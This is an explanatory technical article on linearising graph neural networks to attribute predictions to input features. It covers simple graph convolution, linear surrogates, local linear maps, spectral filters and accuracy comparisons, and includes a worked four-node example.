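# Linearising graph neural networks to see which features drive their predictions

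## What a graph neural network computes and what it means to linearise one

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by links. The nodes may be papers joined by citations or atoms joined by chemical bonds. The network gives each node a list of numbers, called its representation, and updates it using the node's current representation and those of its neighbours. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes how the same updating scheme is used to classify papers, predict whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth, and forecast the world's weather.

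The nonlinear steps in a trained GNN make it hard to see how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. Linearising the network means replacing it with a linear model whose weights a person can read, or using such a model to describe it. Several quite different procedures do this, and they can identify different features as important for the same network.

### From features to logits

Two matrices hold the data. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature. The adjacency matrix A has a one wherever a link joins two nodes and a zero elsewhere. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers and 5,429 citation links, as a test. Each paper has 1,433 features that record the words in it, so asking which features drive a prediction means asking which words do. The task is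 to sort the papers into seven classes using training labels for only 20 papers per class.

Sorting papers in this way is node classification, with one prediction per node. In graph classification, the network predicts a single label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is active against a virus. To do this, it must pool information from its nodes. For example, Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) sum the final node representations in *B-cos GNNs* and compute the prediction from the total.

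Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) is the standard simple case. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, break each of its layers into three stages. The layer first mixes every node's representation with its neighbours', then multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights W, and finally applies an activation, a nonlinear function that acts on each hidden unit separately. The usual activation is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest alone. In symbols, a layer turns the representations H into

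ReLU(S H W),

and the first layer starts from H = X.

S is the normalised adjacency matrix. It is A + I, where adding I links every node to itself, with the entry for nodes i and j divided by √((dᵢ+1)(dⱼ+1)), where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of node i. If all nodes have the same number of neighbours, multiplying by S takes a plain average over each node and its neighbours. Otherwise the weights differ a little from those of an average, but calling it an average is accurate enough for most purposes.

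The last layer has no ReLU. It produces one score per class for each node, the logit, and the softmax function turns a node's logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Kipf and Welling's two-layer network is therefore

softmax(S ReLU(S X W₀) W₁).

Because S appears twice, features can travel two links before they reach a prediction.

### A network small enough to work by hand

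Take four nodes in a ring, 1-2-3-4 and back to 1. Every node has two neighbours, so each nonzero entry of S is 1/√(3·3) = 1/3, and S = (A+I)/3. There are two features:

x₁ = (6, 0), x₂ = (0, 3), x₃ = (0, 9), x₄ = (0, 0).

f1 and f2 are the two features after the first round of averaging. The network has two hidden units, ReLU(f1−f2) and ReLU(f2). Its output is the sum of the two units, averaged over neighbours once more. The network has no biases, and only one class's logit matters here.

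For node 1, the first average is over nodes 1, 2 and 4, which gives (6+0+0, 0+3+0)/3 = (2, 1). The first hidden unit is ReLU(2−1) = 1 and the second is ReLU(1) = 1, so the hidden sum is 2. Repeating these steps for the other nodes gives the rest of the table.

| Node | Input features | Averaged features (f1, f2) | ReLU(f1−f2) | ReLU(f2) | Hidden sum | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 0) | (2, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
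| 2 | (0, 3) | (2, 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10/3 |
| 3 | (0, 9) | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 4 | 11/3 |
| 4 | (0, 0) | (2, 3) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last column averages the hidden sums, so node 1's logit is (2+4+3)/3 = 3. If the competing class had a logit of zero, softmax would give node 1 a probability of about 0.95 of being in this class. Node 3 has no link to node 1, but its value of 9 contributes to node 1's logit through nodes 2 and 4.

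### Why linear weights can be read, and what ReLU does to them

A linear model computes a logit as a constant plus a weighted sum of the features. Molnar explains in *Interpretation* that increasing a numerical feature by one unit changes the outcome by that feature's weight, provided the other features stay fixed. A feature's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value, and the contributions and the constant add up exactly to the logit.

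Because of this additivity, different ways of measuring a feature's importance give the same answer. One way is to delete the feature and see how far the logit falls; another is to keep only that feature and see how far the logit rises above the constant. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on auditing GNNs, proves that in a linear model, such as a one-layer GCN without an activation, the two measurements agree for any set of features and equal the sum of the set's contributions. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) reach a similar conclusion for any scoring method that meets three common requirements: the scores sum to the change in output from some baseline input, a feature with no effect scores zero, and the scores of two models add when the models do. On a linear model, every such method scores a feature as its weight times its difference from its baseline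 value, so these methods can disagree only when the model is nonlinear.

With ReLU, deleting a feature and keeping it alone give different values for its contribution, even in the four-node network. Node 1's hidden sum is 2, computed from the averaged features (2, 1). Deleting f2 gives ReLU(2) + ReLU(0) = 2, so f2 seems to contribute nothing. Keeping only f2 gives ReLU(−1) + ReLU(1) = 1, so f2 seems to contribute 1. For f1, deletion gives a contribution of 1 and keeping it alone gives 2. The losses from deletion add up to 1 and the gains from keeping each feature alone add up to 3, so neither total matches the hidden sum of 2.

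The weights also change from node to node, so f1 has no single weight across the graph. At node 2 the first hidden unit receives 2−4 and outputs zero, so f1 could double without changing the hidden sum there. At node 1 each increase of 1 in f1 raises the hidden sum by 1.

Still, ReLU is a simple nonlinearity. Each hidden unit at each node is either on, and passes its input through, or off, and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of ons and offs, the network is a linear model. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (Villani and McBurney, 2023) writes out the weights and the constant that a GCN applies under each pattern. However, the number of patterns can be very large. Two hidden units at each of four nodes make eight on/off switches and at most 256 patterns. A GCN with 16 hidden units on Cora would have 43,328 switches.

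All of this concerns features, with the graph held fixed. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) shows that a ReLU network with graph convolutions is locally linear in X, but that with more than one such layer it is not locally linear in the links. Feature weights are therefore always specific to a given graph, and they are a poor guide to what would happen if its links changed.

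### Four procedures

**Activation removal** deletes the ReLUs between layers, so that the weight matrices multiply into one, and then trains the resulting linear classifier from scratch on the true labels. Wu and colleagues call this simple graph convolution (SGC). They suspected that most of a GCN's benefit comes from averaging over neighbours rather than from the activations. *Feature Expansion for Graph Neural Networks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applies similar algebra to a range of architectures, not only the GCN. It ignores the activations and splits each architecture into learned weights and fixed features built from X and the graph.

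**A linear surrogate** is a linear model fitted to the outputs of a trained network, which is left unchanged. *Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) uses an SGC as the surrogate and adjusts its weights to match the network's class probabilities as closely as possible. The fit doesn't require the true labels or access to the network's internal workings, and one surrogate serves for every node in the graph.

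**The local linear map** needs no fitting. It is computed by running the network on one input, recording which hidden units are on, and multiplying the weight matrices together with the off units removed. The resulting matrix, plus a constant if the network has biases, reproduces the output exactly at that input and at any other input with the same pattern of on and off units. Wang and colleagues describe the regions of inputs that share a pattern as usually infinitesimal unless special training has enlarged them.

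**Training for a readable map** changes the network in advance. Groß and colleagues observe that a ReLU network's output can always be written as an input-dependent matrix times the input, but the matrix's entries may not be meaningful. They replace the usual weights and ReLUs with B-cos transforms, whose output is large only when the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. The matrix at each input then contains directions the network has learned to respond to. In their experiments, this change slightly reduces accuracy.

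These procedures do not all describe the same thing. Removing the activations produces a new model whose weights are fitted to the labels, so they describe how neighbour-averaged features relate to classes in the data. The GNN it replaced could have relied on entirely different features. A surrogate fitted across the graph describes the overall behaviour of one trained network, while the local linear map accounts for a single prediction of that network. The linear map of a B-cos network also accounts for a single prediction, but of a network designed to be interpretable.

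Even when a model is linear to begin with, one has to choose between explaining the model and explaining the data. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality in 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. One way of assigning credit gives body mass index a score of zero, because the model doesn't use it. Another, which shares credit among correlated features, gives it a positive importance. Chen and colleagues argue that the right method depends on the purpose. Someone refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to find the pattern in the data and cares little about any particular model. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide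 from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that what holds for a model may not hold for the process that generated the data, especially if the model is a bad one. This caution applies to anyone who, like the biologist, wants to learn about the data and uses activation removal to do it.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation of a network can sound right but misdescribe what the network computes. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) therefore distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's computation, from plausibility, which is how well it agrees with what people take to be the right reason. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful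 explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because nothing in it would lead the judge to doubt it.

Asking people whether an explanation looks sensible therefore cannot establish that it is faithful. Anyone who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Bahi adds that outside synthetic data there is rarely a known correct explanation to compare with, which makes faithfulness much harder to establish than plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even when a network is built to be readable, the claim that it is readable needs the same tests as any other.

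Researchers differ on how strictly to define faithfulness. Groß and colleagues reserve "faithful" for explanations that reflect the actual computation rather than approximate it with a separately fitted surrogate. Jacovi and Goldberg think nearly every method would fail an all-or-nothing standard, so they want faithfulness judged by degree. The graded sense is more useful for linearisation because it lets a surrogate count as more or less faithful depending on how closely it tracks the network. Pereira and colleagues prove a bound on unfaithfulness that loosens as the fitting error grows.

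Either feature could plausibly drive the logit of 3 at node 1 of the ring. The node's own features are (6, 0), which suggests the first. Three other facts suggest the second: it adds up to 12 over the four nodes, against 6 for the first; all four nodes lie within two links of node 1; and the largest hidden values in the table come from the unit that depends only on f2. Neither explanation follows the arithmetic from the inputs to the output, so we can't yet tell which feature drives the logit.

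## Removing the activations and comparing architectures in linear form

In the four-node network, every step from the input features to node 1's logit is a matrix multiplication except the ReLU. Researchers delete activations to get a simpler classifier, which they then train, and to write different architectures in a common form so that they can compare what information each one can use.

### From a GCN to logistic regression

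The two-layer GCN computes softmax(S ReLU(S X W₀) W₁). Deleting the ReLU gives

softmax(S S X W₀ W₁).

S multiplies from the left and mixes nodes, while W₀ and W₁ multiply from the right and mix features. With nothing nonlinear between them, the order of the two operations makes no difference. All the averaging can come first, as S²X, and the weights can merge into one matrix, Θ = W₀W₁. A network with K layers becomes

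softmax(S^K X Θ),

which is SGC. The ReLU prevents this regrouping because an average of ReLUs is not the ReLU of an average. Averaging 3 and −3 and then applying ReLU gives 0, but applying ReLU first and then averaging gives 1.5.

Merging the weight matrices usually doesn't limit what the linear model can represent. On Cora, a GCN with 16 hidden units has 1,433 × 16 weights in W₀ and 16 × 7 in W₁, or 23,040 in total, while the merged matrix Θ has only 1,433 × 7 = 10,031. Any Θ of that size is the product of some W₀ and W₁, because there are more hidden units than classes. Any loss of expressive power therefore comes from removing the ReLU.

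Thekumparampil and colleagues (2018), in *Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Semi-supervised Learning*, had already removed the intermediate activations to understand the GCN better, and called the result a graph linear network. Wu and colleagues pointed out that computing S^K X requires no learned weights, so it can be done once, before training. Training then amounts to ordinary logistic regression on the averaged features, which is a convex problem, so it can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best. With a penalty on large weights there is exactly one best solution, so two people who fit SGC to the same data will get the same Θ, whereas two GCNs trained from different random starts can have quite different weights.

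In SGC, each feature value's contribution to a node's logit is the value times the share S^K gives to the node where it occurs, times the feature's weight in Θ. On the ring, S² gives a share of 3/9 to the node whose logit is being computed and 2/9 to each of the other three. The second feature's value of 9 at node 3 therefore adds 9 × 2/9 = 2 times that feature's weight to node 1's logit.

These shares are the same for every feature. If a word in a cited paper counts half as much as the same word in the paper itself, then so does every other word in the cited paper, and training can't change this ratio. We can use Θ to see which words matter for a class, but not whether they matter more in the paper or in its neighbours.

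### Why S^K is a low-pass filter

A feature's values form a low-frequency pattern across the nodes when linked nodes have similar values, and a high-frequency pattern when the values differ sharply between linked nodes. Averaging over neighbours barely changes low-frequency patterns but flattens high-frequency ones, so it acts as a low-pass filter, like an audio filter that keeps the bass and removes the treble.

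The ring is small enough to show this exactly. One round of averaging leaves the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, shrinks (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) to a third of their size, and shrinks the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) to a third while flipping its sign. Any four values are a weighted sum of these four patterns, so two rounds preserve the mean and shrink every deviation from it to a ninth. The first feature starts as (6, 0, 0, 0), with a mean of 1.5, and ends as (2, 4/3, 4/3, 4/3). Node 1 goes from 4.5 above the mean to 0.5 above it.

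On a general graph, the patterns are the eigenvectors of L = I − S, a version of the graph Laplacian, and each pattern's eigenvalue λ is its frequency. One round of averaging multiplies a pattern by 1 − λ, so K rounds multiply it by (1 − λ)^K. These multipliers depend only on the graph and K, not on the labels, so the filter is fixed and Θ can only weight the filtered features.

The links from each node to itself, called self-loops, help the filter weaken jagged patterns. Without them, each node on the ring would take the average of its two neighbours only, and the alternating pattern would flip sign at full strength. After two rounds it would return to its original values, so the filter would pass the most jagged pattern as easily as the smoothest. Wu and colleagues prove that adding self-loops always lowers the highest frequency. On Cora it falls from 2 to about 1.5, so two rounds reduce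 the most jagged pattern to about a quarter of its original strength.

Too many rounds of averaging erase the feature differences that distinguish nodes. *Dissecting the Diffusion Process in Linear Graph Convolutional Networks* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that each round is a coarse numerical step, one unit of time long, in the equation for heat spreading along the graph's links. K rounds therefore simulate K units of time, and when K is large the graph approaches a uniform temperature. The paper proposes choosing the total time separately from the number of steps and taking smaller steps, each of which mixes a little of SX into X. On Cora, the best total time was about 5.3. The modified model is still one fixed matrix multiplied by X and Θ, so its weights are as readable as those of SGC.

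A low-pass filter suits graphs with homophily, where linked nodes tend to belong to the same class. In graphs with heterophily, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes, S^K removes the differences between a node and its neighbours, which may contain the useful information.

### A common form for other architectures

Sun and colleagues write the activation-free version of a GNN as

H = Σₜ Φₜ(X, S) Θₜ,

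where H holds the logits. Each Φₜ is a block of features that depends only on the data and the graph, and each Θₜ is a matrix of learned weights for that block. To find the blocks, one writes down the network's update rule, deletes the activation, substitutes the rule into itself until only X is left, and collects the terms.

Without activations, a GCN layer computes Hₖ₊₁ = S Hₖ Wₖ. Substituting each layer into the next gives S^K X W₀W₁…W_{K−1}, which contains one feature block, S^K X, however many layers the network has.

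Some GCNs have skip connections, which feed the original features back in at every layer. Their rule is Hₖ₊₁ = αₖ X Vₖ + S Hₖ Wₖ, where Vₖ is a second weight matrix and αₖ sets the strength of the connection. Two layers give

H₁ = α₀ X V₀ + S X W₀

H₂ = α₁ X V₁ + α₀ S X V₀W₁ + S² X W₀W₁.

There are now three blocks: X, SX and S²X. With K layers there are K + 1.

Polynomial spectral models define their filter directly, as a polynomial in L applied to the features, which lets them keep high frequencies as well as low ones. ChebyNet uses the Chebyshev polynomials, P₀ = 1, P₁ = x and Pₜ = 2xPₜ₋₁ − Pₜ₋₂, with a weight matrix for each. GPRGNN first passes each node's features through a small neural network, then applies a sum of powers of L, each with a learned coefficient γₜ. Removing the activation merges the network's weights into one matrix W, so GPRGNN becomes Σₜ γₜ L^t X W. APPNP is similar,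 but a single constant α, chosen before training, determines all its coefficients.

| Architecture | Rule without activations | Fixed blocks | Learned weights on block t | Can features have different weights at different hops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, SGC | Hₖ₊₁ = S Hₖ Wₖ | S^K X only | W₀W₁…W_{K−1} | No, S^K sets the mix |
| GCN with skip connections | Hₖ₊₁ = αₖ X Vₖ + S Hₖ Wₖ | X, SX, …, S^K X | α_{K−1−t} V_{K−1−t} W_{K−t}…W_{K−1} for t < K; W₀…W_{K−1} for t = K | Yes |
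| ChebyNet | H = Σₜ Pₜ(L) X Wₜ | P₀(L)X, …, P_K(L)X | Wₜ | Yes, after conversion to hops |
| GPRGNN | H = Σₜ γₜ L^t X W | X, LX, …, L^K X | γₜ W | No, all features share one profile |
| APPNP | Hₖ₊₁ = (1−α) S Hₖ + α X W, with H₀ = X W | X, SX, …, S^K X | α(1−α)^t W for t < K; (1−α)^K W for t = K | No, α sets one profile |

A hop here means one round of averaging. S²X combines features from nodes up to two links away, including the node's own features, because a two-step path can stay at the node or return to it.

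In the skip-connection network, every block has one weight matrix that appears in no other block. W₀, for instance, appears only in the weights for S^K X. Training can therefore adjust the weights at one distance without changing the others, so the linear form can give a word a positive weight for a class when it appears in the paper itself and a negative weight when it appears in the papers cited.

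ChebyNet has the same freedom, but its weights need converting before they show how neighbours' features affect a prediction. With K = 2, its third block is 2L²X − X, which expands to X − 4SX + 2S²X. A positive weight on this block therefore puts a negative weight four times as large on the features averaged over one hop. Someone who took the third block to mean "two links away" could get the sign of a word's effect wrong.

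### Shared weights and near-collinear blocks

On Cora with K = 2, ChebyNet's linear form has 3 × 10,031 = 30,093 weights. GPRGNN's has 10,031 and three coefficients. Because the weights on each block are a multiple of the same W, GPRGNN can learn that neighbours matter more than the node itself, but only for all words and classes at once. (Rewriting its powers of L as powers of S changes the coefficients and leaves the sharing intact.)

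Whether this restriction matters depends partly on how different the blocks are, and later blocks closely resemble one another. On the ring, the first feature's column in X has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with its column in SX. The similarity rises to 0.88 between SX and S²X, and to 0.98 between S²X and S³X. It rises because each round of averaging by the filter shrinks everything except the smoothest patterns, so the later blocks contain little besides those same patterns.

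Sun and colleagues state in Proposition 3.1 that Φₜ₊ᵢ tends to become a linear reweighting of Φₜ as i grows. Taken literally, this is too strong. Node 4 of the ring has the features (0, 0), so any reweighting of X leaves them at zero. Repeated averaging moves them towards the means of 1.5 and 3, so S^i X does not become a reweighting of X, however large i is. The claim does hold on graphs like this one when both blocks come late in the sequence, which is the case that matters. Sun and colleagues also measure the similarity between each new block in GPRGNN and the blocks before it, and find that it rises from the first added block to the fourth. Some of that rise may come from the measure, which takes the best match among a growing number of earlier columns.

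Theorem 3.2 then works out what happens to a model with shared weights if one block is exactly a reweighting of another, Φ_b = Φ_a M. The output is

γ_a Φ_a W + γ_b Φ_b W = Φ_a (γ_a I + γ_b M) W.

If the two blocks are exactly collinear, so that Φ_b = Φ_a M, the second block adds nothing to what the model can express. With shared weights W, a model with Φ_a alone and the weights (γ_a I + γ_b M)W would produce the same output. Giving each block its own weights doesn't change this, because Φ_a W_a + Φ_b W_b equals Φ_a (W_a + M W_b), which is again a model with one block.

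Sun and colleagues conclude in Theorem 4.1 that separate weights make the optimum easier to reach than shared weights do. Suppose the best weights on Φ_a alone are W*. A model with shared weights must satisfy (γ_a I + γ_b M)W = W*. For given coefficients, this has as many equations as unknowns and may have no solution if γ_a I + γ_b M is singular. A model with separate weights must satisfy W_a + M W_b = W*, which has twice as many unknowns as equations and always has a solution, for example W_a = W* and W_b = 0.

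Separate weights also did better in experiments, though the differences were modest. They were more accurate than shared weights in all 16 comparisons, which covered four datasets and polynomials of order 2, 4, 8 and 16. The gain was 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points on the citation network CiteSeer and 0.9 to 2.0 on Cora. On Chameleon, a heterophilic graph of Wikipedia pages, it was never more than one point, which is within the variation between runs. The experiments can't show how much of the gain came from easier training and how much from letting words have different effects at different distances, since the early blocks are far from collinear.

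The extra freedom that helps training makes the weights harder to interpret. If Φ_b = Φ_a M, infinitely many pairs of W_a and W_b give identical predictions. Importance can therefore shift from one hop to another without changing the output, which makes a ranking of features by hop unreliable.

The same paper uses the decomposition to measure how much the node features matter. Its model, FE-GNN, has polynomial blocks with separate weights, plus a block built only from the links, which contains the leading principal components of the adjacency matrix. On Squirrel, another graph of Wikipedia pages, removing the links-only block lowers accuracy from 68% to 43%, while removing the neighbour-averaged features has almost no effect. On Cora, removing the links-only block makes almost no difference, but removing the averaged features lowers accuracy from 89% to 71%. A ranking of words would explain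 a good deal about a classifier on Cora but rather little about one on Squirrel, where most of the useful information is in who links to whom.

### What learned attention does to the linear form

Every entry in the table depends on S being fixed. Graph attention networks replace S with averaging weights that they compute from the representations of the linked nodes, using learned parameters. If C(X) is the matrix of these weights, the block is C(X)X, and changing a feature changes both the value being averaged and the weights. Removing the activations between layers therefore doesn't make the network linear in X. Thekumparampil and colleagues built such a model by replacing the fixed averaging in their graph linear network with attention.

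Sun and colleagues leave learned attention out of their analysis for this reason, although they include an attention network in their accuracy comparisons. Freezing C at its values for a particular input would give a linear map that shows how much each neighbour's features contribute under those attention weights, but it would miss any feature that acts by changing the weights.

The linear form also leaves out interactions between features. For example, a model without activations cannot capture the effect of a word that matters only when another word is absent.

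### Reading a graph through fixed components

Some recent models take the separation into fixed blocks and learned weights as their starting point and are built that way from the beginning. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Fully-inductive Node Classification on Arbitrary Graphs*, introduce GraphAny, a classifier that one can train on a single graph and then apply to others with different features and classes. It combines five linear models, each of which uses one block:

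X, ĀX, Ā²X, (I − Ā)X and (I − Ā)²X.

Ā is an adjacency matrix whose rows each sum to one, so ĀX and Ā²X are low-pass blocks. The last two are high-pass blocks, built from the differences between nodes and their neighbours. On a new graph, each model's weights are fitted to the labelled nodes by least squares, without iterative training. A small neural network then sets how much each of the five predictions counts at each node. Its only inputs are measures of how far apart the five predictions are at that node, so it can transfer to a graph with an entirely different vocabulary.

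Some blocks are much more useful than others. On Cora, X alone gives an accuracy of 53%, Ā²X gives 78% and the high-pass blocks give less than 25%. On Wisconsin, a small heterophilic graph of university web pages, X alone gives 80%, more than any other block. Across 31 datasets, Ā²X was the best block on about half.

GraphAny's weights follow this pattern only loosely, and they depend on its training graph. After training on Wisconsin, it spreads its weight fairly evenly over the five blocks, but after training on Arxiv, a homophilic citation graph, it concentrates on ĀX and Ā²X, even when classifying the same graphs. The best block is among the two with the highest weights on 65% of datasets after training on Wisconsin and 77% after training on Arxiv. The version trained on Arxiv reaches 65% accuracy on Wisconsin, well below the 80% X achieves alone. The weights show how GraphAny combines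 its predictions, but they are at best a rough guide to which distances matter in a graph.

There is also an algebraic reason for care. The five blocks have different names but contain only three independent ones, because (I − Ā)X is X − ĀX and (I − Ā)²X is X − 2ĀX + Ā²X. Let B₁ to B₅ be the weight matrices of the five models and a₁ to a₅ the weights GraphAny gives them at some node. The total weights on the underlying features are then

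- on X: a₁B₁ + a₄B₄ + a₅B₅
- on ĀX: a₂B₂ − a₄B₄ − 2a₅B₅
- on Ā²X: a₃B₃ + a₅B₅.

To find how much a page's own words count, one has to add up the contributions of three of the five models. A small a₁ doesn't mean the node's own features are unimportant, since the high-pass models use them too. These totals also treat a₁ to a₅ as constant, but in GraphAny they change with the features, much as attention weights do.

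A fixed list of blocks limits what a model can find. Gutteridge, Bronstein and Dong (2026) point out in *Can Graph Foundation Models Generalize over Architecture?* that no block in GraphAny reaches further than two links. They built a test in which each node has a random number and its label is the sign of the sum of the numbers on the nodes k links away. GraphAny did little better than chance for any k above 1. Adding Ā³X and Ā⁴X didn't solve the problem, and lowered its average accuracy on 25 standard datasets by about 5%. Their own method, GOBLIN, searches for suitable blocks on each new graph and keeps four of them. It exceeded 90% accuracy for every k from 1 to 8. The weights of a model with only short-range blocks therefore can't show whether distant nodes matter.

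Xiong, Yeap and Ban (2026), in *Operational Feature Fingerprints of Graph Datasets via a White-Box Signal-Subspace Probe*, use a longer list to diagnose datasets. Their classifier, WG-SRC, has nine named blocks: the raw features X; five low-pass blocks, which average over up to three hops with two normalisations; and three high-pass blocks of differences. It gives every column a Fisher score, which is high if the column's values differ a lot between classes and little within them, and keeps several thousand of the best columns. It then combines a linear classifier fitted by ridge regression with one that measures how far a node lies from the typical variation within each class.

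To summarise a dataset, Xiong and colleagues multiply the size of each selected value by its column's Fisher score, average the results within the raw, low-pass and high-pass groups, and express the three averages as shares. They also rerun the classifier without some of the blocks. The table gives the shares and accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Raw share | Low-pass share | High-pass share | Accuracy, all blocks | Accuracy, no high-pass | Accuracy, raw only |
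|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon-Computers | 15 | 70 | 15 | 78.7 | 79.7 | 63.5 |
| Amazon-Photo | 13 | 72 | 15 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Chameleon | 0.3 | 61 | 38 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 44.7 |
| Cornell | 28 | 35 | 37 | 75.4 | 71.1 | 77.3 |
| Texas | 29 | 31 | 40 | 86.3 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| Wisconsin | 35 | 33 | 33 | 84.3 | 79.2 | 88.6 |

On the two Amazon graphs, which link products that people buy together, the removal results match the shares. The low-pass blocks dominate the shares, and the classifier does slightly better without the high-pass blocks. The raw features have their largest share on Wisconsin, where using them alone works better than using all nine blocks together.

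The shares and the removals agree less well on Chameleon, where high-pass blocks have 38% of the signal but removing them lowers accuracy by only half a percentage point. This is probably because a classifier that still has the raw and averaged features can reconstruct most of the difference between them, a redundancy that also affects GraphAny. The shares are also calculated from the Fisher scores and feature values, without the fitted classifier's weights. A high share therefore means that a group of blocks separates the classes well, but the classifier may not rely on it. The removals are better evidence, though the test sets for Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin have only 37, 38 and 51 nodes, so one node changes accuracy by two or three percentage points.

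WG-SRC as a whole is nonlinear because its second classifier uses quadratic distances. But the ridge regression alone averages 81.2% over the six datasets, compared with 81.0% for the full system. Someone who mainly wants readable weights could drop the second classifier without lowering the average.

### Removing the ReLU from the four-node network

Without the ReLUs, the hidden sum in the four-node network is (f1 − f2) + f2 = f1. The second feature cancels, and the combined weights are Θ = (1, 0). Each node's logit is now its first feature after two rounds of averaging. At node 1 the logit is 6 × 3/9 = 2, which comes entirely from the node's own first feature, and the second feature appears irrelevant.

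| Node | Logit of the trained network | Logit without the ReLUs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10/3 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 3 | 11/3 | 4/3 | 7/3 |
| 4 | 3 | 4/3 | 5/3 |

The weights (1, 0) describe a different function from the trained network. Setting the second feature to zero at every node lowers node 1's logit from 3 to 2 in the trained network but has no effect in the linear version. Node 1 also has the joint lowest logit in the trained network but the highest in the linear one.

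The whole discrepancy comes from the first hidden unit, which receives −2 at node 2 and −1 at node 4. The ReLU turns both values into zero. Without it, they cancel part of what the second unit adds at those nodes. Averaged over nodes 1, 2 and 4, the reduction is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, the gap between 3 and 2.

SGC discards these leftover weights and retrains, so it could give the second feature a large, small or zero weight, depending on the nodes' classes.

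If the competing class has a logit of zero, the trained network and the linear version agree on the class of all four nodes, so comparing the predicted classes would not show that deleting the ReLUs had changed the function.

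## Measuring the accuracy lost without activations

On some real graphs, SGC predicts about as well as the GCN it simplifies. In those cases, SGC can replace the GCN, and its weights then describe the model in use, though not the original GCN.

### How to run the comparison

Training only SGC and a GCN shows how large the accuracy gap is, but not what causes it. Two more models help to find the cause. The first is a linear classifier on the raw features X, which ignores the links. The second is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that processes each node separately, trained on the averaged features S^K X. Each model in the table can use something that the one above it can't.

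| Model | What it can use in addition |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on X | The node's own features |
| SGC | Neighbours' features |
| MLP on S^K X | Interactions between averaged features |
| GCN | Activations between rounds of averaging |

If the first model matches SGC, the links aren't helping, so one can drop them and read the weights of a simpler model. Wisconsin may be such a case, because raw features alone did well there.

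All four models need the same training, validation and test nodes, and the same number of tuning attempts. For SGC, tuning means trying several values of K and several penalties on large weights. The amount of averaging affects accuracy a good deal. Wang and colleagues made linear models competitive with many nonlinear ones by tuning the heat-diffusion time. An SGC with a badly chosen K would make the activations look more valuable than they are.

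It is best to vary both the random seed and the data split, take the difference in accuracy between the two models on each split, and average the differences. Varying only the seed isn't enough, because SGC's result hardly changes from seed to seed. Gaur and Sharma (2026), in *Closed-Form Node Classification with Exact Graph Unlearning*, point out that error bars from different starting weights and from different splits measure different kinds of variation.

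Small gaps in accuracy are hard to measure. The usual Cora test set has 1,000 papers, so a gap of 0.4 percentage points is four papers, and the standard error of each model's accuracy is about 1.2 points. Comparing the models only on the papers that exactly one of them classifies correctly is a more sensitive test. If there are 50 such papers and the GCN is right on 27, it leads by four, a difference that 50 coin tosses could easily produce.

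One should also decide in advance what difference in accuracy counts as negligible, say one percentage point, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that margin. Failing to find a significant difference is much weaker evidence that the loss is negligible, because a gap of several points could easily go unnoticed on a test set as small as Wisconsin's.

Average accuracy can also hide a loss on one kind of node. Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, evaluated six GNNs on five datasets and found that nodes whose neighbours share their class tend to be easier to classify, even in graphs where such nodes are rare. Comparing the models separately on nodes with many same-class neighbours and on nodes with few can reveal such a loss.

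### Results on homophilic graphs

The first evidence that activations might be dispensable came in 2019, when Wu and colleagues compared SGC with a GCN on three citation networks. SGC scored 81.0% on Cora against the GCN's 81.4%, 71.9% against 70.9% on CiteSeer, and 78.9% against 79.0% on PubMed. It was also within 0.6 points of a GCN on all five text classification datasets tested, and scored higher on four. On Reddit, a graph of 233,000 posts, the GCN ran out of memory, so there was no direct comparison.

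Wu and colleagues tuned SGC more carefully than the GCN. They searched for SGC's best weight penalty on each citation network but ran most of the competing models, including the GCN, from those models' published code. A GCN tuned as carefully might have done better.

Gaur and Sharma's comparison is a much harder test for the linear model. They ran GCNs with settings that other researchers had tuned for each dataset, including the depth, normalisation and skip connections. They compared these with SGC, fitting its weights by ridge regression, which solves a single linear system and needs no iterative training. The table gives both models' test accuracies in per cent on the same splits of seven homophilic graphs.

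| Dataset | SGC with ridge regression | Tuned GCN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 84.0 | 85.1 | −1.1 |
| CiteSeer | 73.7 | 73.3 | +0.4 |
| PubMed | 80.7 | 81.2 | −0.5 |
| Amazon-Photo | 96.3 | 96.5 | −0.1 |
| Coauthor-CS | 96.0 | 96.1 | −0.1 |
| Coauthor-Physics | 96.7 | 97.5 | −0.9 |
| WikiCS | 79.9 | 80.5 | −0.6 |
| Mean | 86.8 | 87.2 | −0.4 |

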